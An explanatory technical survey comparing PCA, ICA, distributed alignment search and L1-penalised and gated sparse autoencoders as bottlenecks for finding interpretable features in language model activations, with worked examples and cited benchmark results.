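# Comparing bottleneck designs for learning interpretable features from language model activations

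## How a bottleneck turns activations into readable units

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, but in a language model those computations run on long vectors of numbers that people cannot read. Researchers often train a second, very simple network to rewrite each vector in a restricted form and then rebuild the original from it. This restriction, called the bottleneck, is meant to make the rewritten form something a person can interpret. Some bottlenecks keep only a few dimensions, some allow only a few units to be active at a time, and some permit only entries from a fixed list. The choice of bottleneck affects which of the language model's distinctions are preserved and which are blurred or lost.

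### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the dominant architecture, every layer then computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running total, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out for layer ℓ as

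h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the embedding, Attn is the attention step that moves information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the step that transforms each token's vector on its own. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token. Its length d runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, though some take them from inside an MLP.

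The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate at a time. For the residual stream there is little reason to expect this to work. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that connect to it in the same way, and get a model with identical behaviour, so in theory no coordinate is special. (In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally blames Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension.)

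The coordinates inside an MLP, called neurons, are more likely to be individually meaningful, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Many neurons are still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The model also had a clear direction for Arabic script, but no neuron clearly represented it. When the team checked the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, only one neuron had any Arabic, in a single example.

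### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation. Suppose a model represents each feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A model can therefore represent more features than the space has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, since a feature that is present also produces a small activation along the directions that overlap with its own. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

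The same team trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show why sparsity matters. Three feature directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, then measuring the activation along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which are the features' true strengths. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is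 zero, so no method can distinguish it from the activation of an input with no features.

If superposition is the right picture, there are more directions worth finding than the activation's d coordinates, and any one activation uses only a few of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". To find more than d directions, researchers use autoencoders with far more than d units.

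Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons could still be polysemantic. Some recent studies also find that neurons in the wide MLP layers are easier to interpret directly than the usual argument suggests.

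### The encoder and the decoder

Nearly all the designs share one scheme. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and g is a function that differs between designs. Training adjusts these parameters to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Some designs add a penalty on z to this objective. The language model stays fixed, and training uses no labels for what the activations mean.

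Each entry of z is a latent, a learned unit of the autoencoder. Row i of W, together with b, determines which activations switch latent i on. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full reconstruction is x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, where n is the width, and the set of all decoder directions is the dictionary. To interpret a latent, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. The researcher can also check the interpretation by removing the latent's contribution and seeing how the language model's predictions change. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reached 16 million on activations from GPT-4.

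Without a restriction on z, the reconstruction error can be zero even though the code is no more readable than the activation. This happens if n is at least d, g does nothing, W and D copy their inputs, and b and c are zero. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and is the common choice of g, does not prevent this if the code has 2d latents. For example, the activation (3, −1) can become the code (3, 0, 0, 1), which lists the positive parts first and the sizes of the negative parts second. The decoder subtracts the second half from the first to recover the activation. When g does nothing, any invertible W paired with its inverse as D also gives zero error, so minimising the error does not favour one set of directions over another.

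In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a model complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", then overwrote parts of its activations with values from a version of the sentence with a different name. When they trained the autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, they could shift the prediction by overwriting fewer latents than principal components (the directions of greatest variance). This advantage disappeared when they set the penalty to zero.

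### Three kinds of constraint

| Constraint | What it limits | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions | The number of coordinates in the code, kept below d | Every coordinate can take any value on every input |
| Few active latents | How many latents are nonzero on one input | The width, which can far exceed d; which latents are active, and how strongly |
| Few discrete codes | The vectors available for building a replacement, which come from a finite list, the codebook | Where the listed vectors lie; which of them an input gets |

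Three bottlenecks reconstruct the activation (3, 1) differently. A one-dimensional code that keeps only the diagonal line through (1, 1) returns (2, 2), the nearest point on that line. A sparse code with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) that allows one active latent returns (3, 0). A codebook containing (4, 1), (0, 2) and (−2, 0) returns the closest entry, (4, 1). It would return the same vector for (3.5, 1), because it can only select an entry, not scale it.

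The first two rows of the table reflect different assumptions about the data. A low-dimensional code has to represent every input with the same few coordinates, while a sparse code can use a different few latents for each input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for sparsity in *Position* on the grounds that a body of text spans many concepts but a single passage contains very few. Designers enforce sparsity either inside g, which sets all but a few latents to zero, or through a penalty. The usual penalty is L1, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' sizes and also makes active latents too small (shrinkage). Some designs combine both constraints by selecting a few small subspaces and letting the code vary freely within each.

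How tight a constraint is depends on the total number of latents as well as the number active per input. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches d. They also describe an infinitely wide autoencoder with only one active latent per input, which could reconstruct perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation but would reveal no structure.

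### Measuring sparsity, error and similarity

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. If three tokens activate 2, 1 and 3 latents, L0 is 2. Every active latent counts equally, whether its activation is 0.2 or 30. However, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts only latents whose activation is above a tiny cut-off.

Variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations:

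average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation.

A variance unexplained of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always predicting the mean. Suppose the data are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the sparse code above returns (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each squared error is 1. The mean is (2, 2), and each activation lies at squared distance 2 from it, so the variance unexplained is 0.5. Many papers report one minus this figure, the variance explained. A single dominant direction can greatly inflate the variance explained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction.

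A small error in x̂ can affect the language model's predictions much more than a large one. A third measure is therefore the model's loss when x̂ replaces x and the rest of the model runs as usual. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p for a token falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after the replacement, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

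Researchers commonly compare that rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the activation to zero. If zeroing would push p down to 0.01, a loss of 4.61, the reconstruction has recovered (4.61 − 0.92) ÷ (4.61 − 0.69), or about 94%, of the loss. Gao and colleagues distrust this measure because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2% on it. A more informative figure is that GPT-4, running on the reconstructions, had the same loss as a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

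Cosine similarity, the dot product u·v divided by ‖u‖‖v‖, compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Identical directions score 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. On synthetic data, where the feature directions are known, researchers use it to find the decoder direction most similar to each feature. They also use it to match directions between the dictionaries of two training runs. To measure how crowded a space is, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) takes each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature and averages these values over all features. On this measure, the three directions at 120 degrees score 0.5 and a perpendicular set scores 0.

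### Latents and features

A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. A latent is a unit that the autoencoder has learned, and it may or may not match a feature. Papers often use one word for both. Bricken and colleagues call their autoencoder's units features. Peng and colleagues do the same and reserve "concept" for the meaning, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the unit a "latent" to distinguish the two. "Feature" is also hard to define. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively preferred the third.

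A bottleneck can reconstruct activations well and still learn the wrong latents. The simplest case is two features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their strengths are always equal, every activation lies on the diagonal, and a single latent pointing along it reconstructs them all perfectly with an L0 of 1. The correct pair of latents has the same reconstruction error but needs an L0 of 2, so these measures favor the merged latent, even though its cosine similarity to each true feature is only 0.71.

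An autoencoder can blend correlated features even when they are separable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average, and allowed their autoencoders only 5 active latents. An autoencoder they built by hand from the true feature directions had a mean squared error of 4.88. The one they trained reached 2.73 by blending correlated features, so minimising the error led it away from the true directions.

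The gap between reconstruction and feature recovery can be very wide. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran four sparse designs on synthetic activations in which some features were far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. Shi and colleagues treat preserving the language model's behaviour as a separate claim from identifying the feature directions, and each claim needs its own evidence.

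Nobody knows the full set of true features in a real language model, so an autoencoder's latents can't be checked against them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for whether an autoencoder was working but found none satisfactory. They relied instead on reading examples by hand, how often latents were active, reconstruction error, and toy models where they knew the true features.

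## Projecting activations onto a few dimensions

The simplest bottleneck keeps a few directions of activation space and discards the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions that preserve the most variance. It has an exact solution and few settings to tune, so researchers often use it as a baseline for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Principal component analysis

First subtract the mean from every activation, so that x averages zero. Then choose r perpendicular directions of length 1, with r smaller than d, and make them the columns of a matrix V. The code is z = Vᵀx, a list of r numbers, and the reconstruction is x̂ = Vz. PCA finds the V that minimises

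average of ‖x − VVᵀx‖².

Since VVᵀx is the perpendicular projection of x onto the chosen subspace, Pythagoras's theorem gives ‖x − VVᵀx‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖Vᵀx‖². ‖x‖² does not depend on V, so minimising the error means maximising the variance that the code keeps. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, the average of xxᵀ, are the directions v for which Cv = λv, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. The best V consists of the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the error is the sum of the other eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1, keeping two components leaves 1/10 of the variance unexplained.

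The error depends on V only through the product VVᵀ. If R is any r × r rotation, then (VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ, so the rotated axes VR reconstruct every activation exactly as V does. The data therefore determine the subspace, provided the smallest eigenvalue kept is larger than the largest one discarded, but not the axes within it. PCA fixes the axes by convention, taking the direction of greatest variance first, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. These axes need not line up with features, for instance because principal components are always perpendicular and feature directions can overlap.

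The three directions at 120 degrees from the discussion of superposition show what can go wrong. Let them be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose each feature is present alone, with strength 1, on a third of inputs. The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is

C = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.5].

The variance is 0.5 in every direction of the plane, so PCA does not favor any axis. Keeping only one component loses half the variance. If that component is the horizontal axis, the first feature is reconstructed exactly, but the other two both become (−0.5, 0) and can't be told apart. Keeping both components reconstructs all three features exactly, but only by copying the activation.

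A code with three non-negative latents, one per direction, does much better. As in the earlier example, a ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is present, so the decoder rebuilds each of the three inputs exactly from a single active latent.

### Fixing the axes and modelling noise

Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the activations, rescaling the principal components so that every direction has variance 1. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives an intuition for why this might find features: an interpretable direction is usually selective, with values near zero on most tokens and large values on a few, whereas a random direction mixes many features and looks close to Gaussian. One measure of this difference is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred coordinate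 divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, and rare large values increase it.

Suppose two independent features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is present on 10% of inputs with strength 1. The variance is 0.09 in every direction, so PCA again cannot identify the feature directions. But the excess kurtosis is about 5.1 along each feature and only 2.6 along the diagonal between them, and ICA can use this difference to recover them. ICA relies on the features being independent, which features of text often are not. It also returns at most d components, so in the 120-degree example it returns at most two axes for three features.

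Factor analysis changes the treatment of noise. It models an activation as

x = μ + Λf + ε,

where μ is the mean, f is a short list of shared factors, Λ is a matrix of their directions, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. Suppose three coordinates all carry the same signal, with variance 1, and a fourth carries unrelated noise with variance 5. The direction shared by the first three has variance 3, so the first principal component is the noisy fourth coordinate. Factor analysis can assign that coordinate's variance to ε and use its factor for the shared signal.

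Rotating the factors leaves the fit unchanged, so factor analysis, like PCA, leaves the choice of axes open. Its noise model is also an awkward match for the residual stream, because it assumes that each coordinate has its own noise, and those coordinates are in theory arbitrary.

### Comparisons with sparse dictionaries

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared the interpretability of sparse dictionaries, principal components, independent components, random directions and the residual stream's own coordinates. For each unit, GPT-4 wrote a description from text on which the unit was active. A language model then used the description to predict the unit's activation on other text, and the unit's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores were modest even for the sparse dictionary, whose first five latents in layer 1 scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of these,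 described as the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55.

On average, the sparse latents scored far above all the alternatives in early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they scored little better than the baselines. The dictionaries may have been worse in the final layer, or the test may have worked less well there, because late latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output and the descriptions used only the input text.

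The comparison also put ICA at a disadvantage because, as Liu and Han note, it used an unoptimised off-the-shelf routine, which can be slow and can fail to converge on language model activations. In their own tests on GPT-2 Small, standard ICA converged on 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to the same length, and counting a layer as converged once 95% of its components had stabilised, raised this to 10. They then sampled 150 converged components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and human annotators found a usable label for 142 of them. One component, which responded to gaming language, was strongly active on advice about a "jungler" and a dragon, but not on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

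They also trained classifiers to recognise topics and other properties of a text from a handful of components or latents. ICA clearly beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs, although it had far fewer units to choose from. Most ICA components had only a moderate cosine similarity to the nearest SAE decoder direction, so the two methods did not find the same features. In one sentence about a visit to a bank, ICA components stayed active across "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked on a single token. The weak result for ICA in 2023 was therefore partly due to the software, though better software does not remove the limit of d components.

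Delisle and Tan provide the best comparison with PCA on reconstruction, giving each method the same number of coefficients. They left the first principal component out of the score because it accounts for about 97% of the variance in GPT-2. That component also makes an SAE's most important latents less reproducible. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components for every token, while an adaptive version chose the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token. The SAE had 4d latents and kept the 64 most active.

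| Model | Fixed PCA | PCA chosen per token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

*Variance unexplained outside the first principal component, with 64 coefficients.*

The middle column separates two advantages of the SAE. Adaptive PCA keeps the same perpendicular axes as fixed PCA but lets each token use a different subset of them. In GPT-2, this change accounts for 45% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE. The rest comes from replacing those axes with a larger, learned dictionary. Across the nine models tested, choosing axes per token accounted for 23% to 57% of the gap.

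The comparison slightly favors PCA, because the SAE had to use some of its 64 latents to reconstruct the first component as well. But a sparse code also records which 64 latents are active, which PCA doesn't need to do because its components are fixed, so the two codes hold different amounts of information even with the same number of coefficients.

A low-dimensional projection can still be enough for a narrow question. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) examined a model before and after preference tuning, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. It reports that copying four components of the tuned model's activations into the original model reproduced nearly the full effect of the tuning on its preferences, although those components held only about 15% of the variance. The share of variance a projection keeps can therefore be a poor guide to how much of a particular behaviour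 it preserves.

### Learning a subspace from labels

If a researcher already knows which property to look for, variance need not enter into it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns a subspace by testing what it does. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, giving activations x and x′ at the same layer. The method replaces the part of x inside the subspace with the corresponding part of x′:

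x_new = x + VVᵀ(x′ − x).

The model then continues from x_new. Gradient descent adjusts V until the output is what it should be if only the chosen property had changed. Only this objective differs from PCA. The projection still has the form VVᵀ, and rotating V within its subspace still makes no difference.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if its two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is true if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. Inputs (0, 1) produce (−0.34, 0.94), and inputs (1, 1) produce (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays false even though the first input should now count as 1. This happens because the first input is encoded along a single direction that combines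 both neurons. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is true.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing this method with unsupervised ones. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. One test takes the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the continent subspace from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The score averages how often the target attribute changes correctly and how often the other attributes stay the same.

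The language model was Llama2-7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier, trained on the attribute, selected which PCA components or SAE latents to swap. The SAE had 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty. Another method learned which of the activation's original coordinates to swap by training on the outcomes of swaps. The training objective for a multi-task version of DAS also required other attributes to stay fixed.

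| What the swap replaces | Entities not used in training | Prompts not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Selected SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected original coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA did no better than swapping everything. The SAE scored higher, partly because some of its swaps had little effect. For cities not used in training, swapping its latents left other attributes unchanged 82% of the time, but changed the target attribute only 24% of the time. Plain DAS changed the target 73% of the time, but left other attributes unchanged only 51% of the time. The multi-task version of DAS left other attributes unchanged 90% of the time and changed the target 57% of the time.

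These SAE results come from an early design trained on a fairly small set of sentences, and the methods used labels in different ways. *MIB* (2025) offers a fairer test with newer models and publicly released SAEs. It used the outcomes of swaps to select principal components, SAE latents and original coordinates, so those three methods differed only in their axes. For the continent attribute in Gemma-2, the scores at the best layer were 70 for principal components, 72 for SAE latents, 71 for the original coordinates and 85 for DAS. For the country attribute, the original coordinates scored 65, close to DAS at 67 and well ahead of the SAE at 56. Labels thus help most when they are used to learn the axes, and using them only to select from axes learned without labels recovers just part of the benefit. Better unsupervised axes may also exist. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits many local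 factor models instead of one global projection, and it beats PCA and SAEs on RAVEL by 3 to 16 points.

To provide the labels for DAS, someone must propose the property in advance and supply pairs of inputs for which the correct output after a swap is known. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among methods that start from a hypothesised algorithm and then search for it in the activations. DAS cannot produce a list of features nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to train a dictionary. The search can also be laborious, since such methods have to try every layer and token, as *HyperDAS* (2025) points out. The original version of DAS also needs a separate search for the size of the subspace, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced with a learned boundary.

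The resulting subspace is also not necessarily small or readable. On RAVEL, scores for most attributes were highest with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, although the multi-task version already scored well with about 4% of them. Some attributes were also hard to separate. None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested could easily change a city's country without changing its language, which suggests that the model itself links the two.

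A subspace can score perfectly when tested for a variable and still not represent that variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace where swapping values between inputs always had the effect expected if the subspace encoded whether the first word implies the second. On closer analysis, the subspace encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

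A failed search is even harder to interpret. *MIB* looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. No method did better than chance on Gemma-2, and the results on Llama-3.1 showed only faint signs of success. The models may do addition without such a variable, or they may represent it in a form that no linear subspace can isolate.

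## The L1 penalty and its side effects

Training a sparse dictionary requires keeping most latents at zero. Early sparse autoencoders for language models used the L1 penalty, which limits the total size of the latents' activations instead of the number of active latents. Gradient descent can minimise this total, but the penalty also makes active latents too weak and can worsen the directions the dictionary learns.

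### Penalising size instead of number

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it, but the number of active latents doesn't respond to tiny changes such as an activation falling from 3 to 2.99. The count changes only when an activation reaches exactly zero, where the count has no derivative. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 30 of 16,384 latents for a single input. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

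The usual substitute adds up the activations. Since a ReLU keeps them from being negative, the training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

where a larger λ gives a sparser code. The penalty has the same slope, λ, for every active latent, however small its activation. This is why it can push weak latents all the way to zero. A penalty on squared activations has a slope that fades near zero, so it leaves many latents small but still active. L1 is also convex, which means that for a fixed dictionary the search for the best code cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training the dictionary at the same time removes that guarantee. It is also hard to know in advance what L0 a given λ will produce, so researchers usually train several autoencoders with different values.

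The L1 penalty also depends on the scale of the decoder, whereas the number of active latents does not. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 and a decoder direction of length 1. Dividing its encoder weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its decoder direction by 10 reduces its activation to 1 and its penalty to a tenth, but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this for every latent during training could bring the total penalty close to zero without switching any latent off.

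There are two standard ways to close this loophole. One is to reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. The other is to include the length in the penalty, as λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, so that an activation of 10 with length 1 incurs the same penalty as an activation of 1 with length 10. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses the second method and notes that the first needs careful coordination with the Adam optimizer.

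### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

Consider one latent with a decoder direction of length 1, and an activation that lies along that direction with strength s. If the latent takes the value a, the reconstruction error is s − a. With a factor of ½ to simplify the derivative, the cost is

½(s − a)² + λa, for a ≥ 0.

The derivative with respect to a is a − s + λ. Setting it to zero gives a = s − λ. If s is smaller than λ, this would be negative, so the best allowed value is 0. The solution is therefore

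a = max(s − λ, 0),

which is known as soft thresholding. With s = 5 and λ = 1, the latent takes the value 4. The correct value, 5, has no reconstruction error but costs 5 in total, while 4 costs ½ + 4 = 4.5. This underestimation is shrinkage. (Without the factor of ½, the latent loses λ/2 instead of λ.)

The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent by the same amount, so weak ones shrink by a larger fraction. With λ = 1, a signal of 5 loses 20% of its strength, but a signal of 1.5 loses two thirds. A penalty on the number of active latents would instead add λ to the loss for any nonzero value, so the best choice would be either a = 0, which adds ½s² to the loss, or a = s, which adds λ. With λ = 1, every signal above about 1.41 would keep its full strength.

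The form of a ReLU encoder causes the same difficulty. An encoder that computes ReLU(s − 1) outputs zero for signals below 1, which is useful if they are mostly interference from other features, but it also subtracts 1 from every signal above 1. Increasing the encoder weights can correct the output at one signal strength but not at all of them. For example, ReLU(1.25s − 1.25) correctly gives 5 for s = 5 but gives 1.25 for s = 2.

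Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x is not a reliable way to measure shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction is usually shorter than the original even when it is unbiased. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² ÷ average of x̂·x.

The factor γ is the number that minimises the squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. An autoencoder that always returns 4 for a signal of 5 has γ = 16/20 = 0.8. One that reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 0) has γ = 9/9 = 1, because it misses the second direction but reconstructs the first at full size. On a one-layer language model, L1-trained autoencoders had γ below 1, and the shrinkage increased with λ.

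### The pull toward merged latents

L1 also affects which directions the training objective favors. In the earlier example, two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) always occur together. If both have strength 1, separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2, while the merged latent along the diagonal needs an activation of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41.

The features need not always occur together. If each is sometimes present alone, three latents can share the work: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair. Inputs with a single feature still cost 1, and inputs with both cost 1.41 instead of 2. When the strengths are always 0 or 1, a ReLU encoder can implement this with

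ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(1.41(x₁ + x₂ − 1)).

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the first latent now stays at zero whenever the second feature is present, so it no longer detects the first feature reliably. The L1 penalty also favours extra directions within a subspace, because an activation lying between two decoder directions incurs a smaller penalty when it has its own latent.

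Since L0 favours the merged latent too, a method that penalises the count can remove shrinkage and still learn merged latents.

### Re-optimising the magnitudes

If shrinkage were the only problem with L1, correcting the activations after training would be enough. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing L1-trained autoencoders with top-k ones, which keep only the k largest latents and need no penalty. They ran each encoder and recorded which latents were active. They then kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the non-negative latent values that gave the lowest reconstruction error.

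The re-optimised values were higher on average in the L1-trained autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had made the original values too small. In the top-k autoencoders, the values did not rise on average, and individual changes were smaller. Reconstruction improved noticeably in both designs, but the correction closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of the gap must come from which latents the encoder selects or from the dictionary.

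In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a small synthetic model that compresses 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions. The autoencoders had 128 latents, with about 4 active at a time.

| Design | L0 | Average change in active latents | Reduction in its own reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| Top-k | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

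The last column compares each autoencoder with itself before the correction, so it does not measure how much the gap between the designs has closed. The top-k result shows that encoders also make errors unrelated to shrinkage. Some activations were too high and others too low, and correcting them removed almost two thirds of the error without changing the average. Correcting magnitudes leaves the decoder directions unchanged. In Bal's experiments, L1 autoencoders at this sparsity had a close match for only 77% of the features that the model represented, while top-k autoencoders had one for all of them.

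In an early fix, described in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) also adjusted an autoencoder after training. They modified and fine-tuned it, reducing its mean squared error by 9%. Later fixes changed the training process.

### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that the encoder does two jobs, deciding whether a latent is active and estimating how strongly. The penalty is useful for the first and harmful for the second. Their gated autoencoder therefore computes two quantities for each latent:

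gate: π = W_g x + b_g

magnitude: m = ReLU(W_m x + b_m)

The code uses the magnitude where the gate is positive and zero elsewhere:

zᵢ = mᵢ if πᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

If the gate opens only when s − 1 is positive and the magnitude is s, a signal of 0.8 gives 0 and a signal of 5 gives 5. The threshold still blocks weak signals but no longer reduces strong ones.

To avoid the extra compute of two full sets of encoder weights, the gate and the magnitude share their directions. Row i of W_m is row i of W_g multiplied by a learned positive number, exp(rᵢ). Apart from this scale, the two differ only in their biases. With shared directions, the gated encoder is equivalent to a linear encoder followed by a jump activation, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Training separate weights gave slightly worse results.

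The on-off decision has no useful gradient, so the training loss works with the positive part of the gate instead:

‖x − x̂(z)‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖².

The first term trains the actual reconstruction, and the second keeps most gates closed. On its own, the second term would close all of them, so the third trains the gate values to give a good reconstruction too. Together, the second and third terms are the ordinary L1 loss applied to the gate. The gate values therefore shrink, but this does little harm because the code uses only their sign. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't influence the dictionary, and unfreezing it made the results worse.

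Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The extra decoder pass adds up to 50% to the compute for a training step, so they compared each gated autoencoder with an L1 autoencoder that had 50% more latents. The gated version had a γ close to 1 and gave better reconstructions at the same L0 at nearly every site. In typical settings, it used about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity.

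To find out why, they took a trained L1 autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated version. Like the experiment by Gao and colleagues, this result suggests that L1 also worsens the directions.

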